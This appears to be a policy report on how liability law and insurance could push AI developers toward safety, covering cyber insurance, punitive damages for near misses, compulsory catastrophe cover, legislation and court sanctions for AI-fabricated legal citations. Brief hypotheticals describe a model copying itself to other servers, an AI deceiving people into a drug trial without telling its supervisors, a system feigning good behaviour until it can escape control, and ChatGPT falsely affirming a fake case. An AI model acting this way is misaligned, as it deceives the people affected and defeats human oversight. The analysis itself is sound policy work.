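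This can leave the public worse off than if the insurer had done nothing. Suppose lawyers halve q, so that liability costs the firm $4 per error instead of $8, and the insurer passes on the saving. With $1 of lost business, each error now costs the firm $5 rather than $9. Its best error rate rises from a third of the market level to about 45% of it, so there are a third more errors even though nobody has been careless or broken a rule.

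Woods and colleagues interviewed 69 people, including 28 lawyers, 20 technical investigators and 16 people from the insurance industry, about how companies respond to cyber attacks. A company that discovers a breach typically calls its insurer's hotline, which a law firm often runs. The lawyers help choose the investigators and often hire them on the company's behalf, so that they can argue the findings are confidential legal advice.

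Most of the lawyers discouraged formal reports or written recommendations, because a victim's lawyer could use them to show that the company had neglected an obvious precaution. Some edited reports line by line. One investigator described a long dispute over whether he could write that a server "was vulnerable". One of the largest American cyber insurers saw an investigator's report in fewer than 5% of claims. Most insurers accepted this as in their interest, but a minority of underwriters objected that the lack of reports stopped them from learning which precautions worked.

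American courts encourage this behaviour. Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, in *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity*, explain that a judge is less likely to keep a report confidential if it recommends security improvements or if many people have read it. After a breach at Capital One, the court counted it against the bank that dozens of technical employees, presumably the people who needed to fix the problem, had received the investigators' report. It was also unclear whether a company that showed a report to its insurer would lose the right to withhold it from people suing the company.

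It is less clear how much security suffers. Most of the lawyers did not believe that companies were less likely to follow spoken advice than written advice, but the investigators thought written reports helped security staff get money and track progress. The study recorded participants' beliefs and did not measure the effects on their clients' security. Schwarcz and Wolff also co-wrote the study, so it does not independently support their argument.

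*Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* raises a different objection, which applies even if liability reduces accidents. Many injured people already have health insurance. If the business that injured them must also carry liability insurance for the same medical bills, the public pays for both policies, the second through higher prices. Wider liability for AI could therefore make people safer but leave them worse off, if the extra safety were worth less than the cost of the extra insurance.

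### The reply

Trout, writing partly in answer to Schwarcz and Wolff, thinks their account of cyber insurance is out of date. Insurers no longer depend only on a form that customers fill in once a year. They also scan policyholders' systems continuously, with help from the cloud companies that host those systems, and they have agreed on some precautions to require, including multi-factor authentication and software that detects intruders.

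Mott and colleagues provide some support for this. Their interviewees complained about questionnaires but could recite the same list of required precautions, and the researchers concluded that the tighter market had raised the standard of security companies needed before they could buy cover. Such a requirement can change behaviour even if the premium depends only on revenue. But its reach is limited, because only 43% of British businesses had any kind of cyber insurance in 2022.

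The interviewees thought less of external scans. One company's scan raised an alarm about a network that the company had deliberately left unprotected for training, and missed everything else. But scans can be wrong about individual companies and still be useful to an insurer with thousands of customers. *Make better cybersecurity decisions with trusted data analytics*, from Bitsight, which sells security ratings, describes a study in which Marsh McLennan compared thousands of organisations that had suffered incidents with others that had not. Bitsight's ratings were correlated with the incidents. That correlation helps an insurer choose its customers, whether or not the ratings make any of them safer.

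This reply does not include a measurement of how many attacks the new requirements have prevented. Help Net Security reported in 2026 that claims at the insurer At-Bay had become 7% more frequent in a year. That does not show that the requirements failed, since attacks may have increased by more. Settling the matter would require comparing similar companies with and without insurance, which the Marsh McLennan studies did not do.

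Trout also argues that a crude premium is better than none. If an insurer charges by revenue or by how widely a company uses AI, the company pays more as it does more, so it will do less of what is risky. Judging by the model, this effect is real but small for ordinary errors. The earlier firm has a billion uses a year and a 1% error rate. An insurer that expects to pay out $8 per error and cannot observe the firm's precautions would charge 8 cents per use, which gives the firm no reason to make each use more reliable. If the firm raises its price and loses a tenth of its use, it has fewer uses over which to spread the cost of reliability, so its best error rate rises slightly, to 1.05%. The total number of errors still falls by about 5%, from 10 million to 9.5 million, but only because the product is used less.

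Trout largely agrees with the sceptics about lawyers. He writes that an insurer can sometimes get a better return from spending on lawyers than on safety, and that only a change in the law will fix this. He favours clearer liability and rules that require companies to disclose what went wrong. Schwarcz and Wolff also want disclosure, but would rely on it instead of greater liability. They approve of California's 2025 law on advanced AI, which requires large developers to report risks and safeguards, and caps penalties at $1 million even for an incident that kills more than 50 people.

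### Mistakes are easier to price than attacks

Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that many AI failures will be accidents, whereas cyber incidents are almost always deliberate. They expect this to make little difference, because AI is changing so quickly that records of past losses will soon be useless. That is too pessimistic for ordinary errors, because an insurer can test a new model by asking it questions and checking the answers, without waiting for losses. Checking 10,000 representative answers would measure a 1% error rate to within about 0.2 percentage points. The cyber insurer that put the chance of an attack at 0.20% a year would see about 20 attacks a year among 10,000 customers, and the attackers might have changed their methods by the time it had studied them.

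Schwarcz and Wolff mention insurers that have for years guaranteed the performance of AI systems at narrow tasks. These policies, which they regard as a minor exception, are the most relevant case for judging whether insurance can reduce ordinary errors. Even so, a test measures only how often a system is wrong. The insurer must still guess how many of those mistakes will lead to a claim, and for how much.

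The problem with questionnaires also applies to AI wherever reliability depends on what people do with a system's answers. A law firm may truthfully state that its lawyers review everything a model drafts, but an insurer cannot cheaply find out how closely they read it. The cost of inspection is also a problem for AI, though less severely, because one test of a popular model is useful for every customer that relies on it. But each business adds its own instructions, data and checks, and the premium on a small policy will not cover the cost of an expert to examine them.

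AI insurers also cannot simply adopt the precautions that cyber insurers have agreed on. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply underwriters with evidence about AI risks, examined 357 publicly reported AI incidents from roughly April 2025 to March 2026. *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don’t Know They’ve Lost Cover* (Hinton, 2026) reports that no standard cybersecurity measure would have helped in 329 of them. Public reports are a skewed sample of what goes wrong, but the result is easy to explain, since a second proof of identity, for example, does not stop an authorised user from getting a wrong answer. Some ordinary errors have an obvious precaution, such as looking up every case a brief cites, but insurers would have to work out how to prevent others, such as bad advice from a chatbot.

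Almost all of the sceptics' arguments apply when someone is trying to make an AI system fail. Trout is right that testers can attack a live AI system cheaply before an insurer writes a policy, but they may miss weaknesses, and an attacker needs only one. Insurance Journal's *The AI Boom* (2026) warns that faster and cheaper tools for finding software vulnerabilities are already undermining the assumptions behind cyber insurance, and the same tools will be available to people who attack AI systems.

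The lawyers' advice is the part of the cyber record most likely to recur with ordinary AI errors. A company that wants a more reliable chatbot should log the chatbot's mistakes, look for patterns and write down possible fixes. If a customer sues, those logs may show that the company knew about the fault and did not fix it. Unless the law protects such records or requires companies to keep them, greater liability gives a company a reason to avoid measuring the errors it is supposed to reduce.

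## The case that the pressure reaches catastrophes only if the law is changed

Some people accept much of the sceptics' case but think that lawsuits and insurance could make AI disasters less likely, only if the law is changed. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes punitive damages for near misses, so that developers pay for disasters they risked but didn't cause. Trout wants the law to require the biggest developers to insure against catastrophes with an insurer that none of them controls.

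### Where insurers could make the most difference

Trout sorts accidents by who gets hurt and by how large and how frequent they are. He calls an accident catastrophic if it is sudden and rare and does more than $100 million of harm. These are his AI examples:

| | Victims are customers | Victims are third parties |
|---|---|---|
| Small and frequent | A user follows a model's faulty advice and suffers minor harm | A model reproduces somebody's copyrighted material |
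| Large and rare | A coding agent puts a bug into a major technology platform, causing widespread shutdowns | A model still in testing copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes |

To find where insurers could help, Trout asks which of these accidents firms have least reason to prevent. A developer will lose customers if its model keeps giving them faulty advice, but it has much less reason to worry about a model escaping during testing. The victims would mostly be people who aren't its customers, and a manager who expects to change jobs in a few years will probably be gone before anything happens. Trout cites research that people often treat very small probabilities as zero. He also cites an economic model in which firms spend even less on safety than their limited assets would suggest if they are more likely to fail from poor profits than from a lawsuit. That could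 describe a start-up that is quickly using up its investors' money.

Regulators make insurers consider rare disasters. In the European Union, an insurer must hold enough capital to survive any year except one so bad that it should come only once in 200 years.

Trout concludes that insurers can do least to prevent small accidents that hurt customers and most to prevent large ones that hurt third parties, but their policies now mostly exclude these larger losses. He bases this conclusion largely on economic theory and does not estimate how many accidents insurers would prevent. His employer, AIUC, could profit if governments made such insurance compulsory.

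The argument applies only to accidents. People who plan an attack cannot insure themselves against its consequences, and Trout writes that insurers "will never replace the police". But his proposed insurance would cover developers for harm from biological and other weapons, because a developer may be liable for failing to stop an attack it did not intend.

### Charging for near misses

Under negligence law, a developer that ran the usual tests before releasing a model would probably owe nothing if a criminal bypassed the model's safeguards and used it for an enormous internet scam. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, thinks this is true even if the developer's engineers knew the safeguards were unlikely to hold. He compares the developer to a driver who hits a pedestrian. A court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether the trip was worth the risk or whether the driver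 needed such a large car. Likewise, it would examine how a developer tested its model, but probably not whether the developer should have released a model that nobody fully understood.

Weil wants courts to treat the development of the most advanced AI as "abnormally dangerous", a legal category that includes blasting with dynamite and keeping a tiger. Developers would then be strictly liable, which would give them a reason to look for precautions that are not yet standard practice, and to delay a release if they found none that worked. In a 2024 letter to California legislators, Anthropic instead favoured liability for developers whose failure to follow best practice contributed to an actual catastrophe. Weil replied that best practice may not be good enough, and that no court may be left to hear the case after the worst catastrophes.

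Strict liability alone does not solve this second problem, because a firm cannot pay more than it has. Weil proposes adding punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a disaster too large to insure. He imagines an AI system that runs a drug trial and cannot find enough volunteers. Without telling its supervisors, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. The developer would compensate those harmed and also pay punitive damages for the risk that a system willing to deceive people would have done something far worse.

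The firm from the first section has $20 billion in assets and a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. It bears only $2 million of the $100 million in expected yearly harm, so punitive damages would have to make up the other $98 million. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, the firm can expect a near miss about once every ten years, and a court would have to award $980 million in punitive damages each time.

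In general, if H is the harm, A is the firm's assets and m is the number of near misses per catastrophe, the award should be

D = (H − A) / m

The yearly probability of catastrophe cancels out of the formula, because a higher probability also means more near misses and so more awards. A court would still have to estimate H and m, which nobody can yet do reliably for AI. Weil wants safety researchers to make this a priority.

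The firm can pay $980 million. A precaution that halved its risk of both near misses and catastrophes would now save it $50 million a year, the precaution's full value to society, instead of $1 million.

If there were only ten near misses per catastrophe, the award for each near miss would have to be $98 billion. The firm could pay no more than $20 billion, and near misses would happen about once in a thousand years, so its total expected cost would be $22 million a year instead of $100 million. With these figures, punitive damages raise the firm's expected cost to the full $100 million a year only if there are at least 49 near misses for each catastrophe.

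The method also assumes that near misses and catastrophes have the same causes. A developer that trained a model to avoid small, obvious deceptions would escape most of the punitive damages, but the model might still deceive people when the stakes were high. Weil warns that a more sophisticated system might behave well until it had a chance to escape human control. Such a system would give no warning, and he accepts that punitive damages would not work against that risk. If warnings turn out to be rare, he would consider requiring developers to get approval before releasing a model, as drug companies must.

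American constitutional law is another obstacle. If the near miss did $10 million of actual harm, a $980 million punitive award would be 98 times the compensation. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. The Court had upheld a much larger multiple ten years earlier in *TXO v. Alliance Resources*, partly because the defendant's scheme could have done far more harm than it did. That gives Weil a precedent for punishing risk, but TXO had acted in bad faith, and a developer whose model caused a near miss may not have.

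### Making developers buy insurance

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who led the *International AI Safety Report*, has called for compulsory liability insurance for AI developers. Through its premiums, a firm would have to pay every year for the risk of a disaster that it may never face or may not survive.

Trout expects little from a badly designed insurance requirement. If every company that builds or uses AI had to carry $100 million of cover, and insurers could choose the exclusions, he thinks insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes and learn what to charge only as claims came in. The richest developers would use captives, insurance companies that they own. Google and Microsoft already have them. A captive pays its owner's losses with its owner's money, so it has little reason to be stricter than the owner.

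His alternative would apply only to the few developers of the most advanced models. They would need at least $2 billion of cover from a financially strong insurer that they did not own. The cover would be for a list of catastrophes, including attacks with biological weapons and failures of critical infrastructure.

No insurer would sell such a policy now. From his conversations with insurers, Trout thinks a few might offer up to a few hundred million dollars of cover for a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the limit, but insurers would probably stop offering cover well before $2 billion. He would prefer the developers to set up a mutual, an insurer they would own jointly and that would return any surplus to them. Each developer would help pay for the others' disasters, so each would have a reason to ask how carefully the others worked. They could also lend the mutual their engineers, who understand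 the technology better than any insurer does. If the developers refused to set up a mutual, the government could force insurers to pool their money in a joint underwriting association, which would charge more than the mutual.

A fair premium for $2 billion of cover against a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster would be $200,000 a year. A premium of 10% of the limit would be $200 million, enough to fund a full payout every ten years. That is twice the expected harm from the $1 trillion catastrophe in the example, and a hundred times what the firm would otherwise expect to pay. Because insurers charge so much for uncertainty, a modest amount of compulsory cover could get more attention from a developer's managers than a small chance of ruin.

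But the premium would make the developer more careful only if it depended on the developer's precautions. If the insurer cut the premium by a quarter for the precaution that halves the risk, the developer would save $50 million a year, which is again exactly what the precaution is worth to society.

Trout also wants the insurer to inspect developers, pay for research and require particular safeguards. Compulsory insurance would give the insurer much more power over developers, because a developer that could not get cover would have to stop. But if the insurer were a mutual, which is owned by the companies it insures, a developer's rivals would hold that power. Trout notes that American law already exempts insurers from much antitrust law, though not if they organize a boycott, so the mutual could not arbitrarily shut a developer out. A reckless developer might use the boycott exception to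 contest a justified refusal.

An insurer that covers a whole industry may also prefer low safety standards. In negligence cases, courts judge a firm's care largely by comparing it with the industry's usual practice. The insurer can therefore limit claims by keeping that practice undemanding, and it may even oppose research that would raise the standard. Trout points out this danger himself, which is one reason he wants strict liability to accompany compulsory insurance.

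Critics could add that the insurer would lobby to weaken liability. In response, Trout points to a study of the limits that American states put on lawsuits in the 1970s and 1980s, which found surprisingly little sign that insurers had much influence. But an AI mutual would differ from those insurers because its owners would be some of the richest companies in the world, and all of them would benefit from weaker liability.

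### How much developers should have to pay

Weil and Trout disagree about whether the law should limit what a developer can owe. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, proposed strict liability up to a cap for events that caused a catastrophe or easily could have. Only the developer would be liable, even if another business had been using the model. He argued that premiums would be unaffordable without a cap, and that liability above about $200 billion would lead developers to do less but not to take more care.

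Weil thinks a cap makes sense only if the purpose of liability is to compensate victims. If the purpose is to prevent catastrophes, a developer should have to take the whole risk into account. He accepts that this may sometimes lead developers to do less, since he wants them to hold a model back when its risks rival its benefits.

Trout's argument for a liability cap was stronger when AI companies were smaller. He reasoned that insolvency already limits what a firm can pay, so a cap set well above its assets would barely reduce what it could be made to pay. But at OpenAI's mid-2026 value, its owners could face about $85 million of the $100 million expected harm in the example. A $200 billion cap would cut their share to $20 million.

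Even $200 billion is far more than insurers would cover, so someone else would have to cover the rest. In his CSIS paper, Allen recommends that Congress prepare a layered federal backstop and phase it in. Private insurers would pay up to a limit, and the backstop would pay for catastrophic losses they could not absorb. He worries most that thousands of businesses use the same few models. Insurers normally rely on customers having accidents at different times, but one fault in a popular model could produce claims from all its users at once.

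A backstop can improve safety by getting insurers to sell policies and attach conditions to them, but by itself it gives developers no new reason to be careful. Allen therefore also proposes that governments license independent organizations to verify how companies manage AI, so that insurers know what they are covering.

Government backing could also make matters worse. Economists use the term "charity hazard" for the carelessness that comes from expecting the government to pay. Trout cites the federal terrorism programme, which charges insurers a flat rate, and only after an attack. One study found signs that this programme had made insurers less careful than comparable programmes did in other rich countries. The same concern led the United States to phase out a government guarantee for nuclear operators and make the operators share large losses among themselves.

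Trout answers that governments will rescue victims and important industries after a disaster whatever they promise beforehand, so they should charge for this protection in advance. Governments often set the price badly, as he acknowledges of federal flood insurance. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, asks why the public should underwrite a private technology at all when, unlike vaccination, it does not clearly provide a public good.

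### Reactors, oil wells and terrorism

Nuclear power is the main precedent for Trout's scheme. American utilities were unwilling to build reactors without affordable insurance, so in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which capped their liability, required them to carry insurance and promised government money beyond what the insurance covered. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers. Its engineers inspect each plant and adjust the premium based on what they find, and their ratings correlate with the government regulator's reports.

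The operators also set up a mutual insurer for some of their other losses. Its members must belong to the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. Trout recounts that when one utility ignored the institute's warnings, the institute passed them to the utility's board and the government, and the chief executive lost his job.

Trout gives an example of how well the insurers understood the risk. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of a reactor's operation. A government-commissioned report in 1975 had put it at once in 20,000 years. When the regulator reviewed the actual record in 1992, the insurers' figure turned out to be closer.

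This is weaker evidence of foresight than it seems. The 1981 study came two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, which may already have raised premiums. Premiums also include a charge for uncertainty, so they overstate the risk that insurers expect. If the rate had stayed at 1 in 400, about 100 American reactors running for 40 years would have had about ten serious accidents, but none has melted down since 1979. Trout writes that serious safety incidents have fallen by more than 90%, in no small part because of insurers. But the government and the operators also tightened their own rules after Three Mile Island, and nobody has measured how much of the improvement came from insurers.

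An AI model is also harder to inspect than a power plant. A plant stays on one site, does one job and has one main regulator, while people use a model for millions of purposes and its developer may replace it within months. Tran argues that this makes AI's risks more varied and less stable than those insurers are used to. Weil adds that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but not how to make a very advanced AI system safe. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so a specialized insurer could study each of them closely.

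The best evidence that compulsory cover can prevent harm comes from Texas oil and gas. Producers there could leave polluting wells behind and escape the cleanup costs through bankruptcy. In the early 2000s the state began to require them to post a bond (a guarantee from a third party) of $25,000 to $250,000, depending on how many wells they had. The rule applied to each producer from its next annual licence renewal, so it reached similar firms at different times. In *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (2019), the economist Judson Boomhower used these differences in timing to measure the rule's effects. About 6% of producers, mostly small firms with worse environmental records, left the market immediately. Among those that stayed, the smallest 80% cut their oil production by about 4% on average. Water pollution and other environmental damage fell sharply.

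The Texas rule worked partly by driving out firms that could not afford to clean up after themselves. A $2 billion insurance requirement might drive out a small AI developer, but it would not drive out OpenAI or Google. The Texas bonds also covered damage that happened often enough for the guarantors to know what it cost.

Insurers had no such knowledge of terrorism on the scale of September 2001. Until then, most American commercial policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks did about $80 billion of damage. Insurers paid $32.5 billion of that, and many then excluded terrorism or charged far more to cover it. At Chicago's O'Hare airport, the price of each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Banks often lend only to insured projects, so major construction stalled until the government agreed to share future losses. Private insurers then returned, and specialists began to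 model the risk. The episode is good evidence that government loss sharing can restore cover, but it does not show that the cover prevented attacks.

Trout concludes that insurers price rare disasters fairly well if they have thought of them and badly if they have not. Life insurers, for example, had planned for pandemics and coped with COVID-19, while business-interruption insurers had not foreseen long lockdowns and lost heavily. He suggests requiring AI insurers to look systematically for new threats. That would help more with disasters people can already describe, such as an AI-assisted biological attack, than with failures nobody has imagined.

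### What legislators are doing

No American legislature has adopted Weil's or Trout's scheme. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a bill that, according to Trout, would have made it clearer that developers were liable for certain catastrophes.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill numbered SB 3444, would instead protect developers of the most expensive models from liability for "critical harms". These are events that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or do at least $1 billion of property damage. They must also involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or an AI system that acts without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it. A developer would be protected if it had published a safety protocol, followed it and reported on its tests, and had not caused the harm intentionally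 or recklessly.

The developer would write this protocol itself, and the bill sets no minimum level of safety. A merely careless developer could therefore owe nothing for a disaster whose damages might bankrupt it under current law. Victims of smaller accidents could still sue, because the protection covers only critical harms. But a court might hesitate to award the punitive damages Weil proposes for risking a catastrophe if the developer would have owed nothing for causing one.

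SB 3444 was an OpenAI initiative, according to Cutinello of the Illinois news service The Daily Line. Experts told Fortune (2026) that it was unlikely to pass. Anthropic backed a rival bill, SB 3261, which would make developers publish safety plans and hold them liable when a model seriously harmed a child. In May the Illinois Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments committee, and it had not passed by July, according to BillTrack50 (2026).

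Illinois instead enacted a third bill, SB 315, which the governor signed in July. It requires large AI companies to have independent auditors examine their safety practices every year, according to Edinger (2026), writing before the signing in *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*. Companies must also draw up plans to reduce risks, according to ABC7 Chicago's *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic both testified for the bill, WTTW News reported in *Bill Regulating Powerful AI Models Advances*. The audits could give insurers some of the information they lack, if insurers get to see them.

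Congress could overrule the states. A bipartisan House draft bill from June 2026 would bar them for three years from enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Depending on the final wording, it might block a state law making developers strictly liable. In September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would override state AI laws but impose a duty of care on developers and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. A duty of care usually means liability for negligence, which is less than Weil wants.

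Democrats have since moved towards making AI companies more liable. In October a House Democrat published a draft bill that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. The party won both chambers of Congress in November and is preparing bills on independent testing and company liability, according to EconoTimes' *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability* (2026). It takes control in January, but a Republican president could still veto its bills.

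## Whether sanctions for fabricated legal citations reach the makers of AI systems

Since 2023, American judges have been using sanctions to deter people from citing court decisions that do not exist. The sanctions fall on whoever files the citation, either a lawyer or a person representing themselves, so they affect AI developers only indirectly, if at all.

A language model writes by predicting likely next words. Citations to American cases follow a rigid pattern of two names, a volume number, an abbreviated series of law reports, a page and a year, so a model can produce a convincing citation to a case that doesn't exist. Judge Bush (2026), in *Whiting v. City of Athens, Tenn*, quoted a California ruling that this is more likely when little or no real authority supports what the user wants. Lawyers with weak arguments are therefore the most likely to receive invented citations. Asking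 the chatbot to check does not help much. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made the problem famous, a lawyer asked ChatGPT whether one of its invented decisions was real, and it answered yes.

Many products for lawyers use retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software first searches a database of real decisions and the model writes from the results. This reduces errors, but the model can still misquote a real decision or cite it for something it does not support. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) therefore proposes that evaluators test each legal claim against the source cited for it, because a real citation alone is little evidence that the claim is correct. In United States v. Farris (2026), a court-appointed lawyer used CoCounsel, an AI tool from the legal publisher Westlaw. The cases in his briefs were all real, but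 the briefs contained three invented quotations and misstated what two of the cases had decided.

### Why the person who signs pays

A lawyer who signs a filing in a federal trial court certifies, under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, that existing law supports its arguments and that someone has made a reasonable inquiry. Filing an unchecked citation breaks the rule, whether or not AI produced it. In Whiting, the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, punished two lawyers without learning whether they had used AI, because they refused to answer. The court endorsed the principle that a lawyer should personally read and verify every citation in a filing.

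The developer did not sign the filing and is not a party to the case, so the judge has no reason to ask whether it could have built a better model. This holds even when the judge excuses the lawyer. Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist who keeps a public database of these decisions, lists a 2026 case against Google in which a declaration cited a criminal case that did not exist. The court traced the error to Bloomberg Law, a commercial research service, but penalized no one. It denied sanctions because the lawyer had been neither reckless nor dishonest.

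### From $5,000 to $110,204

Vaquill's *AI Hallucination Sanctions Tracker* (2026) describes 19 American cases in which courts punished lawyers for false citations. Vaquill sells access to a database of American law, and it links each entry to the court's order. These six cases give an idea of the range:

| Case | Date | Fine | Other consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mata v. Avianca, New York | June 2023 | $5,000, shared by two lawyers and their firm | Letters to the client and to six judges falsely named as authors |
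| Noland v. Land of the Free, California | September 2025 | $10,000 | Copies of the ruling to the client and the State Bar |
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky, Oregon | December 2025 and March 2026 | $15,500 | $94,704 of the opponents' legal fees; claims dismissed |
| Fletcher v. Experian, Fifth Circuit | February 2026 | $2,500 | None |
| Whiting v. City of Athens, Sixth Circuit | March 2026 | $15,000 for each of two lawyers | Opponents' legal fees, double costs and possible discipline |
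| Lnu v. Blanche, Ninth Circuit | June 2026 | $2,500 for each of two lawyers | Six-month suspension from practice before that court |

The Whiting fines were unusually large for an appeals court, and the misconduct was unusually extensive. The judges found more than two dozen false citations and misstatements of fact. One brief cited Jones v. Hamilton County to argue that people without lawyers are exempt from a certain kind of sanction, but the page it gave belongs to a case about unfair competition. In the real Jones case, the court upheld just such a sanction. Courts had disciplined both lawyers before for dishonesty, and when the Sixth Circuit asked how they had checked their briefs, they called its order void. The court could fine them only because it found bad faith. If a frivolous appeal results from carelessness alone, the court can still order lawyers to pay the other side's fees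 and up to double its costs.

ComplexDiscovery's *The AI Sanction Wave* (2026) put the Oregon penalties at $109,700, but the two orders in Couvrette add up to $110,204.38, according to Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026). The fine was the smaller part of that total. An Oregon state court had set fines of $500 for each invented case and $1,000 for each invented quotation, and the federal judge, Mark Clarke, applied those rates to 15 cases and eight quotations.

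If courts fine lawyers a set amount per false citation, a lawyer can calculate whether checking is worth the time. Suppose that one in 20 of a chatbot's citations is false, and that courts catch half of the false ones. With a fine of $500 for each one caught, an unchecked citation carries an expected fine of $12.50. For a lawyer whose time is worth $300 an hour, this justifies spending a minute ($5) to find out whether the case exists, but not ten minutes ($50) to read it. Clarke worried about this kind of calculation and gave it as a reason for adding the opponents' fees, which brought the total to about $4,800 for each false case or quotation. At that rate, an unchecked citation would have an expected cost of about $120, and reading the case would be worthwhile.

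ComplexDiscovery suggests a simpler test, in which a firm compares the cost of checking a brief's citations with the total fines it would face if every one were fabricated. This test greatly overstates the expected fine unless the chatbot fabricates every citation.

Making lawyers pay the other side's fees also comes closer to charging them for the harm they did. In *Williams v. Honl* (2026), the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered the lawyers to pay $8,044.25, the amount their opponent had spent dealing with the brief and the court's inquiry into it.

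Penalties also depend heavily on what lawyers do after being caught. The Fifth Circuit wrote in Fletcher that it would probably have been more lenient if the lawyer had accepted responsibility, and the Ninth Circuit said its suspensions were severe because of repeated failures to be candid. A lawyer can therefore reduce the expected penalty by planning to confess promptly, without making any citation more accurate. In the formula from the first section, this lowers L, the size of the payout, much as the cyber insurers' lawyers lowered q, the chance of a payout.

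### How many, and who

Charlotin's database includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false material from an AI system, and some in which nobody confirmed the use of AI. It leaves out false citations that no court noticed. Many entries record only a warning. On 10 October 2026 it held 2,184 decisions worldwide, 1,492 of them American, according to Vaquill. People representing themselves were responsible for 885 of the American cases.

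Vaquill counted 587 American decisions involving lawyers: 4 in 2023, 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025, 361 in 2026 up to 10 October, and one undated. In February 2026, the Fifth Circuit in Fletcher cited Charlotin's count of 239 such cases, which provides a rough outside check because it is not far above Vaquill's 225 through the end of 2025. If 2026 continues at the same pace, it will end with about 466 cases, 2.25 times as many as 2025. The number rose almost fifteenfold from 2024 to 2025.

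Only 158 of the 587 decisions (27%) have a dollar figure. The median, which covers both fines and fee awards, is $3,000. About a fifth of the 587 decisions led to a professional sanction, such as a referral to the state bar.

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Stanford researcher Pfefferkorn examined 114 American cases involving lawyers between June 2023 and October 2025. Half of the 129 firms and offices responsible were lawyers working alone, and another 40% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Only two firms had more than 1,000. The false citations came from the plaintiff's side in 56% of cases and from the defendant's in 31%. Only 34 cases identified the AI tool. Eighteen of those involved ChatGPT and six involved Westlaw's tools.

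These are shares of the lawyers who got caught, and small firms make up much of the American profession, so the study does not measure how much riskier a small firm is. ChatGPT's lead may likewise reflect how many lawyers use it. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) notes that prominent firms, too, were still filing hallucinated material in April 2026.

### Why rising counts do not settle whether fines work

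*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. The number was growing every year, despite predictions that sanctions and newer models would reduce it. The Sixth Circuit similarly wrote in *Whiting* that "smaller fines have plainly been inadequate," pointing to the continuous stream of new cases.

But the number of cases depends on three things, only one of which is how careful people are:

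cases = AI-assisted filings × share with a false citation × share of those that courts catch

If courts caught the same share of false citations in 2026 as in 2025, a 2.25-fold rise in cases would mean that the error rate fell by a quarter if lawyers filed three times as many AI-assisted documents, or rose by half if they filed only 50% more. AI use is growing among people without lawyers. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that detected AI writing in more than 18% of filings by people without lawyers, a share that had risen every year since ChatGPT's release. Courts and opposing lawyers have also learned what to look for, which increases the number of cases even if nobody becomes more careless.

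Repeat offenders provide more direct evidence of whether fines deter lawyers, although there are few of them. Five lawyers in Pfefferkorn's sample appeared more than once, including one whom courts caught four times in 30 days. A Colorado court sanctioned one lawyer in 2025 for a brief full of defective citations and again in 2026 for another false citation. Fines clearly fail to stop some lawyers, but most in the sample appeared only once, and nobody knows how many others started checking their citations after reading about the fines. A better test would compare error rates in random samples of filings from courts with and without fixed fines like Oregon's, so that the result did not depend on who got caught.

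### What a developer has at stake

ComplexDiscovery reported that American courts imposed at least $145,000 in penalties for false citations in the first three months of 2026. The penalties in Couvrette and Whiting made up about 96% of that. The total is too low because it includes only $250 for February. That month, the Fifth Circuit fined the lawyer in Fletcher $2,500, and a judge in Kansas fined three lawyers a total of $11,000, according to Law360's *4 Attys Sanctioned Over AI Hallucinations In Legal Brief* (2026).

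Even several times the $145,000 total would be trivial for the biggest AI developers, whose revenue is tens of billions of dollars a year. A company with $20 billion in yearly revenue takes in $145,000 about every four minutes. Developers paid none of these fines, and a lawyer who tried to recover one from a developer would also have to overcome the liability caps that are common in AI contracts.

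Sanctions can therefore influence developers only through v, the business a developer loses when its tool makes an error. That loss depends on how lawyers respond to the risk of sanctions. They can stop using AI, check its work themselves, or pay more for a tool that makes fewer mistakes.

Lawyers risk more than the median $3,000 penalty. Thirteen of the 19 cases in Vaquill's tracker involved nonmonetary sanctions, and a federal court in Mississippi barred two lawyers from appearing before it for two years. A lawyer who earns $200,000 a year would lose about $100,000 in six months without work, although the Ninth Circuit's suspension applied only to its own cases. Several courts have also made lawyers send the ruling to their clients. In Farris, the court-appointed lawyer lost his payment for the whole appeal.

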